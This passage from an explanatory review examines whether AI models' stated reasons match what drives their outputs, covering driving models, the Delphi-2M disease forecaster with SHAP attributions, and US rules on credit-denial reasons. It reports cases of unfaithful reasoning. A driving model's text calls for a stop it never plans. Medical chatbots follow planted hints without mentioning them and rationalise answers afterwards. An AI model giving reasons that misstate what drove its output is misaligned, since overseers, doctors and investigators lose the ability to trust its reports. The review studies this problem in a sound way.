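They then compared the new path with the one the model had produced from its own text. Their main measure is the average distance between matching points on the two paths:

D(a, a′) = (1/H) Σ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ′‖

Here wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the i-th points on each path and H is the number of points. Suppose the original path has points 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead, and the path after an edit has points at 10, 19 and 27 metres. The distances are 0, 1 and 3 metres, so D is 1.33 metres.

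Some of that shift may come from the new wording and not from the new meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its original text and subtracted the shift that this caused in the same scene:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

If the paraphrase moves the path to 10, 20 and 29 metres, its D is 0.33 metres, and the edit's net effect is 1.00 metre.

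Finally, they blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved, then used that distance as the scale for the other effects. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved 3.28 metres. The rewritten decision had a net effect of 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of that distance. No other change of meaning had a larger effect on any of the four models. The table gives all the effects as percentages of the distance each model's path moved with the cameras blanked, calculated from the published averages.

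| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Another scene's decision | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

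AutoVLA and ORION need normal-looking text in the usual place, but its content matters much less. Telling ORION to do the opposite changed its path no more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Changing the meaning of its text changes the path, but deleting the text has little more effect than paraphrasing it. Most likely, the text can change the path that the images and past motion would otherwise produce, but it normally agrees with them and so adds little. The news forecaster that usually gave the same answer without reasoning may work similarly.

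This measure can overstate the text's importance if the model makes little use of its cameras. The distances themselves are more informative. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the end of its 6.4-second path by about 2.1 metres on average. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres if it keeps its speed and 32 metres if it brakes steadily to a stop. Not every edit turned "stop" into "go", but an average of two metres is small for a model that supposedly acts on its text.

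A weak response to false text can make a car safer. If the text is an instruction to steer into a truck that is visible in the camera images, the car should act on the images instead. But text that has little effect on the driving is also a poor record of why the car moved, so a design that is safer in this respect may be harder to explain.

### Removed objects and stated directions

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the models write new text. They erased the object each model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, using an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, and discarded edits that left visible traces.

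The new text consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

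They do report how often a model that said it would move left or right ended up on that side, a simpler check done on unedited scenes.

| Model and dataset | Scenes where the path matched the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
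| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo results are close to chance, but some of the mismatches may come from the way they were measured. Alpamayo's sentences often describe a small nudge within the lane, and on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still finish to the right of where it was initially pointing. Comparing each path with the centre of the lane would be a fairer test.

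AutoVLA's text predicts its direction very well, but changing the text's meaning barely changes the path. The text and the path may both follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. The text would therefore help an observer in the prediction test, but editing it would do little to help an engineer correct the car's driving.

### Understanding the scene and driving through it

A model may write poor reasons because it doesn't understand which parts of a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes in Boston and Singapore. It sorts what is visible into three groups. A green light that lets the car proceed is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because one step would make them matter, and a parked car out of the way is a distractor. The questions cover what is affecting the car now,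 what would change if the light turned red, for example, and what would have happened if it had already been red.

Chembu and colleagues ran the test on ten driving models and three general-purpose models. Random guessing would score 45.8%. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. The researchers treat Cosmos-Reason-2 as the matching base model for Alpamayo-1.5, which would mean that training for driving lowered the score by about 34 points. They marked answers wrong if their software couldn't read them, so some of the lowest scores may partly reflect badly formatted answers.

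The models that answered questions best did not plan best. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but answered only 54.9% of the questions correctly. Across all 13 models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and driving are decoupled, but 13 models are too few to establish this, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning when it plans. The KAIST edits test this.

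Chembu and colleagues also asked models to plan paths for changed scenes and compared the results with 1,000 reference paths. Some models planned almost the same path as before, some planned wild swerves and others defaulted to stopping. The average error was 4.46 metres for questions about a change in the present and 3.09 metres for questions about a different past. The reference paths are synthetic, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that didn't occur.

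### Hazards that the model registers but does not brake for

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful study for an investigator, although it hardly relies on the text the model writes. The researchers placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and gave Alpamayo-1.5 the camera images. In 58.1% of the paths the model produced, the car would have driven into the space the obstacle occupied. This could be because the model doesn't detect the obstacle, because it can't plan a stop, or because it can do both but detecting the obstacle doesn't lead it to plan a stop.

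They ruled out the first possibility with a probe on the model's visual activations. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. As Cercola and colleagues note, this shows that information about the obstacle is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

To test the second, they intervened while the model was turning random noise into a path. At each step they added a correction to the model's own update:

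x_next = x + Δt · v − η · ∇E

Here x is the unfinished path, v is the model's own refinement and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point, and η sets how strongly the correction pushes the path back. The model's weights stayed the same. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of paths that ran into it fell to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. In 24 replayed drives that required braking for a stopped vehicle, the original model hit the vehicle in 13 and the corrected model hit it in none.

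The model could therefore plan a stop, which leaves the third explanation. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time and found that the record of the car's recent motion influenced the planned travel distance roughly ten times as much as the cameras did. The plan mostly kept the car at its current speed.

The written reasons had even less influence on braking. Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it lay across the lane instead of along it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The model never planned an adequate stop, but an investigator reading those texts after a crash would conclude that the car had decided to stop and that something, perhaps the brakes, had then failed.

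No other diagnosis of an end-to-end model comes as close to the Cruise finding. It locates the fault between detecting the obstacle and planning the path, which suggests a repair. Cercola and colleagues also built a version that estimates the obstacle's position from the model's own activations. On new simulated sites, this version cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, but the improvement didn't carry over to a second simulator with different-looking images. All the hazards were artificial, because recorded drives contain very few cases of a car driving fast towards a stationary object in its lane.

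The problem may not be confined to Alpamayo. Senna is a model that outputs decisions in words. Its decision was to slow or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle as an obstacle, even though it often described the vehicle when there was one.

### Where the studies disagree about Alpamayo

All three studies tested Alpamayo-1.5, but their results differ on how much its text matters. In the KAIST study, it responded more consistently to changes in meaning than any other model. Cercola and colleagues found that swapping its text affected the planned distance less than any other change they made. In a small additional test, Chembu and colleagues gave it reasons for contradictory manoeuvres, and the path didn't change.

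The last result is the easiest to reconcile with the others because it comes from one scene. An average shift of 0.64 metres could come from large shifts in some scenes and none in many others.

The other two studies used different methods. Manalu and colleagues chose edits that changed the decision, whereas text swapped in from another drive may describe much the same action as the original. Cercola and colleagues measured movement along the road and across it separately, while the KAIST measure combines them. If the text mainly influenced steering, both results could be right. But the KAIST study found no relation between the direction Alpamayo stated, left or right, and where the car went, which makes that explanation less likely. Repeating the KAIST edits while measuring movement along and across the road separately would largely settle the question.

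If the cameras have little influence on braking, a text effect one-fifth as large is very small. By either measure, the text has a minor influence on Alpamayo's path.

Further training seems to have made the path depend somewhat more on the stated decision. Manalu and colleagues report that the two Alpamayo versions they tested, R1 and 1.5, share a design, but only 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. Inserting another scene's decision moved R1's path by 2.2% of the camera yardstick and 1.5's by 14.5%. However, the extra training did not make the stated directions match the path.

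### Training a model to mean what it writes

Developers could instead reward a model for giving reasons that fit its driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already has this effect. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared Alpamayo's text from before and after such training. The paths often improved even where the text did not improve or got worse.

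They then trained a separate planner to write its reasons in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision such as "yield". A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
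- whether the path also fits the justification

Pinocchio was trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the link. Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%.

During training, the planner's reward was higher when its path was closer to the human driver's and when Pinocchio gave each link a high probability of being consistent. The reward added the logarithms of those probabilities, so a single link with a very low probability reduced it sharply. Another term rewarded the planner for keeping to the three-part format.

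Foutter and colleagues trained on about 100,000 US driving scenes and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They also used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They then counted how often a model recognised the hazard in its text and, for that reason, responded to it in its planned path.

| Model | Average path error | All five links consistent | Correct response to hazard, in text and path |
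|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% | Not given |
| Rewarded for path accuracy only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 4.5% |
| Also rewarded for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 4.5% |
| Also rewarded by Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Not given | Not given | 4.6% |

Compared with training for path accuracy alone, the critic raised consistency by 18 points but increased the path error by about 4%. That seems a reasonable trade-off if anyone will rely on the text. Consistency was only about 4 points higher than with the simpler reward for matching expert reasoning. Even with the critic, the path did not fit the justification in 29% of cases.

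The hazard result is much weaker evidence. The rates of 7.6% and 4.5% represent five and three correct responses in 66 scenes. Foutter and colleagues describe the advantage as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but it could easily be chance, and every model failed in more than 90% of scenes. Gemini also labelled the critic's training data, added the hazards and graded the results, so any blind spot it has would affect all three.

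Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. A planner could learn to write text that fits a path it would have chosen anyway. AutoVLA already comes close to this, since the directions it writes nearly always match its path but editing the text hardly changes the path. Pinocchio could pass such text if it also fitted the images and was internally consistent, because none of the five links tests whether the text influenced the path. Running the KAIST edits on the trained planner would better test whether its stated reasons had begun to influence its path.

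## Healthcare: tracing a disease forecast back to a patient's history

Delphi-2M forecasts illnesses from a list of earlier ones. It writes no text that a researcher could edit, so an explanation of its forecasts has to start from the medical history it receives. That history suits this well because each diagnosis is a separate item with a date and a clinical meaning, and a researcher can remove one and see how the forecast changes. If a conventional explanation method works on any transformer, it should work on this one.

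### From a list of diagnoses to a yearly risk

A 62-year-old woman's record might list asthma at 9, high blood pressure at 51, heavy smoking and a high body mass index at 55, and gallstones at 60. Shmatko and colleagues use the top-level codes of ICD-10, the international disease classification, and keep only the first occurrence of each, so a second bout of pneumonia adds nothing. They insert "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, so that the model updates its forecast during long healthy stretches.

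For each disease, the model outputs a number whose exponential is a daily rate, λ. The chance of a diagnosis within a year is

P = 1 − e^(−365.25 λ)

A rate of 0.00001 per day gives a 0.36% chance of the disease within a year. If the rates of all possible next entries add up to 0.001 per day, the next entry will come after 1,000 days on average and has a 1% chance of being this disease. The formula treats the rates as constant until the next entry, which is another reason for the "no event" entries.

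Shmatko and colleagues measured accuracy by pairing each person who went on to develop a disease with someone of the same sex and similar age who didn't. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model predicted a higher rate of the disease for the person who developed it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Because the pairs are matched by age, the model can't score well just by predicting more illness in older people.

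| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| UK participants left out of training, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same, at least ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK participants, a later period after a one-year gap | 0.69 |
| Danish registers, a later period after a one-year gap | 0.67 |

The Danish test covered 1.93 million people and used the model without retraining. The fair comparison is with 0.69, not 0.76, so the model performed only slightly worse in another country, even though the Danish data lacked smoking, drinking and body mass index.

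Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as accurately as standard clinical scores, but it predicted diabetes less accurately than a single blood test, HbA1c. When the researchers simulated people's futures from age 60, 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. After 20 years the figure was below 14%. Much of what will happen to a particular patient can't be predicted from the record, however well the forecast is explained.

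### Dividing a risk among diagnoses

Suppose a model gives someone with no diagnoses a yearly rate of 1 per 1,000 for some disease. With diagnosis A alone the rate is 2, with B alone it is 3, and with both it is 12. How much of the rise from 1 to 12 should be attributed to A?

As with the overlapping news articles, the answer depends on the order. A doubles the rate in an empty record but quadruples it in one that already contains B. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders, comes from cooperative game theory. In the form that *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* uses for a clinical model, the value for diagnosis i is

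φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of diagnoses, and the sum runs over every set S of diagnoses other than i, including the empty set. f(S) is the model's output when only the diagnoses in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders of the n diagnoses in which exactly the diagnoses in S come before i. With two diagnoses there are two orders, so each fraction is 1/2.

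Delphi-2M's raw outputs are logarithms of rates, so the example uses natural logarithms too:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | ln(2/1) = 0.69 | ln(12/2) = 1.79 |
| B, then A | ln(12/3) = 1.39 | ln(3/1) = 1.10 |
| Average | 1.04 | 1.45 |

The two averages add up to 2.48, the logarithm of 12, apart from rounding. When they are converted back, the factors are about 2.8 for A and 4.2 for B, which multiply to about 12. The method's main appeal is that the shares always add up to the whole change.

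However, these factors don't show how the two diagnoses interact. If the diagnoses acted separately, the rate with both would be 2 × 3 = 6. The model gives 12, and the Shapley value splits the extra doubling equally between them. A doctor who sees a factor of 2.8 for A can't tell that A alone only doubles the rate, or that having both diagnoses raises it further. A would also get a different factor in a patient without B.

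Twenty diagnoses have more than a million possible subsets, so in practice SHAP software estimates the values from a sample, and the amount of computation becomes a serious problem for long text. Shmatko and colleagues masked one or several entries at a time, replacing each masked diagnosis with a "no event" entry, and recorded how the log rates changed. This largely avoids the problem of deleting digits from numbers written as text, because Delphi-2M saw "no event" entries throughout its training, and they mean roughly what a deletion should mean.

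Some masked histories are still odd. Masking diabetes can leave a patient with diabetic nerve damage but no diabetes. Sex has no neutral value, so the researchers swapped it, which can produce a male patient with a record of giving birth. The averages include the model's predictions for these patients.

### What SHAP showed

In one person's record, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors found the cancer at age 68. Pancreatic cancer is rare, so even a 19-fold rise can leave the absolute risk small. A starting rate of 5 per 10,000 a year, for example, would rise to 95 per 10,000, or just under 1%.

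The cancer diagnosis then raised the person's death rate almost ten-thousandfold. This figure is hard to take literally, because with an ordinary death rate of 0.5% a year, it would imply an average survival of about a week. It may apply only to the first days after a diagnosis, or reflect people whose cancer was first recorded around the time they died.

Shmatko and colleagues also averaged the values over the records of 100,639 people, combining many local explanations into a global one. Most diagnoses raised the rates of others, usually within the same chapter of the disease classification. Pregnancy-related conditions strongly affected one another over five years, but not after ten. Cancers raised the death rate for years, while the effect of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, faded quickly.

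The researchers checked this last contrast with the Nelson–Aalen estimator, a standard method that counts events among the people still at risk and doesn't use a neural network. It showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that the model had learned something real about the records and that the SHAP values reflected it accurately.

### When the explanation is about record-keeping

A pattern in the records may reflect gaps in the data rather than people's health. The UK Biobank combines self-reports, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registers, but some of these sources are missing for some participants and periods. A person whose hospital data are missing appears never to have had any of the diseases that hospitals usually diagnose.

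Delphi-2M learned to predict septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital record than in people who have none. Some of the difference must be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospital data, so missing data alone can create a large difference. If two groups both had 10 cases per 1,000 people, but one had complete records and the other had no hospital data, the records would show 10 cases per 1,000 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, a 14-fold gap. The actual comparison group includes both people whose hospital data are missing and people who didn't go to hospital, so we can't tell from the eightfold figure alone how much of the difference is an artefact.

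A SHAP chart for one patient could therefore show an old hospital diagnosis raising the predicted rate of septicaemia. The chart would be faithful, because the model does respond that way, but a doctor would look for a medical reason and there might not be one.

The artefact did show up in the averaged values once the researchers sorted diseases by the source that supplied most of their records. Diseases influenced others from the same source more strongly. This pattern is not visible in an unsorted chart. To find it, the researchers needed to know where each training record came from, which is information about the data, not the model.

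The researchers also found a problem before training. Participants had to be alive when they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before then. Smoking, drinking and body mass index were recorded when participants joined, so a model could easily learn to associate the sudden appearance of deaths with those entries. To break the link, the researchers moved the entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakens the real effects of smoking and weight in the model, so a small SHAP value for smoking in Delphi-2M doesn't show that smoking is low-risk.

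### Why a large factor is not a cause

Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the dependencies as causes that doctors could act on to change a patient's future. In the pancreatic cancer case, for example, the digestive diagnoses may be early signs of a tumour that nobody had found yet. If so, they are a good reason to order a scan, but treating the digestive conditions would not prevent the cancer.

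A diagnosis can also be a proxy for something else. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that a lifestyle factor with a high SHAP value for cancer may be a proxy for one that nobody can change, in which case advice to modify it would be useless or misleading. Shmatko and colleagues often found SHAP values showing that two diseases influenced each other about equally, which hints at this problem because causes seldom work equally well in both directions. They attribute the symmetry to the model's internal representation, which places diagnoses that occur together close to one another.

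Delphi-2M's input doesn't include prescriptions, so the rate it predicts after a diagnosis is the rate under whatever care such patients usually got. The pneumonia model had the same problem when it rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals treated them so intensively. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes a disease's course under usual care from its course under a different treatment policy. SHAP applied to Delphi-2M explains only the predicted course under usual care.

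The other question, about cause and effect, takes a different kind of study. According to *Decoding the genomic symphony*, researchers have to define the effect they want to estimate, state the causal structure they assume (often as a diagram), account for confounding, and test how much the result depends on their assumptions. A more accurate forecaster or a better estimate of its Shapley values would not replace any of these steps.

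Someone could make the same mistake more vividly with a simulated future, by deleting "smoker" from a patient's record, generating 20 more years, and presenting the result as the life the patient would have after quitting. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that models able to generate realistic trajectories also make it easier to produce ones that look plausible but aren't clinically valid.

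### How far the success carries over

Delphi-2M is the best example so far of Ye and colleagues' claim that existing methods carry over to large models. With only minor changes, the researchers applied SHAP, a standard tool for conventional models, to a transformer. It revealed both medical patterns and a flaw in the data.

But the transfer was easy because Delphi-2M resembles a conventional model in the ways that matter for SHAP. Its input is a short list of meaningful items, it has a sensible stand-in for a missing one, and its output is a number. It also has only 2.2 million parameters, so running it repeatedly on more than 100,000 records takes little compute. The 8-billion-parameter news forecaster is about 3,600 times larger, and the language part of the current Alpamayo driving model is about 14,500 times larger. SHAP uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so size matters mainly because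 larger models need more compute per run. Articles and camera images are a harder obstacle because they aren't divided into items that can be removed cleanly.

Shmatko and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, a list of disease codes and asked for the probability of cardiovascular disease within five years. They told it to return only a number, so it wrote no reasons. If the model were also asked for its reasons, researchers could compare them with a SHAP chart for the same patients, made by masking one code at a time.

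### Asking a language model to justify a diagnosis

Most tests of the reasons language models give for their medical answers use diagnoses or exam questions rather than forecasts. A reason can be medically wrong, or it can be medically right but irrelevant to how the model reached its answer.

*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model Versus a Dedicated Electrocardiogram AI* reports a 2025 test on images of heart tracings. Two clinicians judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations completely incorrect, and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37. Later models are much better at diagnosis, so these rates are probably out of date. Training also helps. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a version of Llama trained to justify diagnoses by formal criteria. In one case, it found that a patient's notes did not meet the criterion of no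 history of cirrhosis, so it treated acute liver failure as likely but not certain. A doctor can check that against the notes, but it is still a justification in Freiesleben and König's sense, and not necessarily an explanation.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its stated reasons. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

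That is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. An exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model may use all of them without needing any particular one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence.

They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their own figures show that accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The confusion comes from comparing two rates with different denominators. Out of every 100 questions, ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that removals spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about a third of the wrong ones, so between four and five right answers were lost and fewer than three were gained.

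Their other experiment is more convincing. When the prompt contained a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis while asking for a second opinion, the model could easily repeat it and give reasons that seem independent of the doctor's suggestion.

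Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed 23.3% of the time overall, 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

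A simpler reading is that a model's answer changes more easily when the model had low confidence in it. The study's other results support this. The researchers also reworded each question without changing its medical content and recorded how often the answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed when a cited concept was deleted | Answer changed when the question was reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
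| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, deleting a detail they had listed as a key factor changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Rewording alters more of the text, so deleting a detail the model had not listed would be a better control. Without that control, the 23.3% could be too low, because clues overlap, or too high, because some answers would have changed anyway.

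In its worked example, the study counts three concepts as causal. Two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions the model drew. Neither appears among the findings given for the patient, so it's also unclear what the researchers deleted.

Even so, grading the text would not replace such tests, just as it did not for news forecasts. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also concludes that measuring faithfulness requires an intervention.

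A model's stated reasons can help doctors even when nobody knows whether they are faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its ordinary output, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Seeing a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

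Part of the 7.2-point advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. The radiologists also followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the ordinary output (25% to 31%), so the study offers little support for its suggestion that reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Earlier experiments with clinicians also failed to find this benefit.

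### Can a clinician review the basis?

In the US, whether medical software is regulated as a medical device can depend on how well it explains its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

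To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers do four things:

- state the software's purpose, its users and the patients it is for
- list the inputs and explain their relevance
- describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation
- show the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing

Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because nobody would have time for the review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

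The new version is more permissive toward forecasters than the one it replaced. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* explains that the FDA now accepts some software that gives a single recommendation or a risk score. In one of the agency's examples, software predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it. The same software would remain a regulated device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A long-range forecaster such as Delphi-2M, which works from diagnoses and a few lifestyle facts, might therefore qualify if it met the review condition. Its developers don't yet present it as ready for clinical use.

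In another example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition because the doctor isn't told exactly which inputs it uses, can't judge whether the training data resemble the doctor's own patients, and has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

A SHAP chart would fill the last of those gaps, and the developer could fill the others with ordinary documentation. Together, they may be enough on paper. For Delphi-2M, the documentation would have to mention that UK Biobank participants are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population.

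It is less certain whether the doctor could then review the basis for the forecast. If the chart shows that an old hip fracture doubled the septicaemia rate, the doctor can confirm the fracture but can't tell whether it matters medically or only shows that the patient's hospital records are complete. In one of the FDA's examples, software for lung patients displays a patient's daily steps beside those of similar people in its database. A disease forecaster could likewise show how many people with a similar history went on to develop the disease, which is evidence the doctor can weigh without trusting the model.

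Clinicians seem to want more than the chart. In interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular professionals found SHAP excellent for a quick overview but wanted "what if" explanations when a forecast looked doubtful. These explanations show how the forecast would change with different inputs. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that SHAP-style attributions, "what if" explanations and simple rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model, though this is useful only if the model is reliable.

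Written reasons have the opposite strengths. A language model can cite a guideline, match it to the patient's test results and note what is missing, and a doctor can check every step. This is close to what the FDA describes in its example of software for kidney failure. But the developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to describe the training data well enough for anyone to judge whether the data suit a particular clinic. And if the FDA is asking for the variables that actually influenced a recommendation, the model's own list isn't good evidence of them, because models have used hints without mentioning them.

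The guidance recommends validating the software's output but includes no test of whether the displayed reasons produced it. A doctor who checks a sound argument and agrees with it is arguably relying on their own judgment, as the law intends, wherever the argument came from. The danger is that a sound argument may omit what actually influenced the output, such as a colleague's guess in the referral letter. A developer could look for such influences before release by adding and removing them in test cases, and include the results in the validation summary that the FDA already recommends.

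## Finance: giving reasons when a language model judges credit risk

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must give them the specific reasons that actually counted against them. This requirement is stricter than the FDA's guidance on medical software. If a language model assessed the application, the lender has to find out what the model's answer depended on. It can ask the model or estimate this with SHAP, but the two methods don't always give the same result.

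### What a US lender must tell a refused borrower

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which puts the act into effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses credit, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them.

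*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender has to name the principal reasons for an adverse action, and that citing internal standards or a failing credit score isn't enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor mattered, so "length of residence" is enough. But it can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to include it.

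For a scoring system that adds up points, the CFPB accepts two ways of picking the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. This invented applicant scored 170 when the pass mark was 210:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
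|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 25 | 95 | 35 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 60 | 20 | 62 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 30 |
| Income | 45 | 40 | −5 | 50 | 5 |

Payment history is the first reason under both methods. The second is debt under one and length of credit history under the other, and the lender may use either method.

In a scoring system that only adds points, each factor's shortfall equals its Shapley value with the sign reversed, provided the Shapley calculation replaces missing factors with the same averages. For such a system, SHAP therefore gives the same answer as a method the CFPB already accepts. A language model awards no points, so the equivalent is harder to identify.

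The CFPB also requires that, when a decision rests on judgment instead of a score, the reasons come from the parts of the record that the person making the decision reviewed. A language model that reads an application and writes a probability doesn't clearly fit either category. In both, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, so a plausible list that the model wrote afterwards would not be enough.

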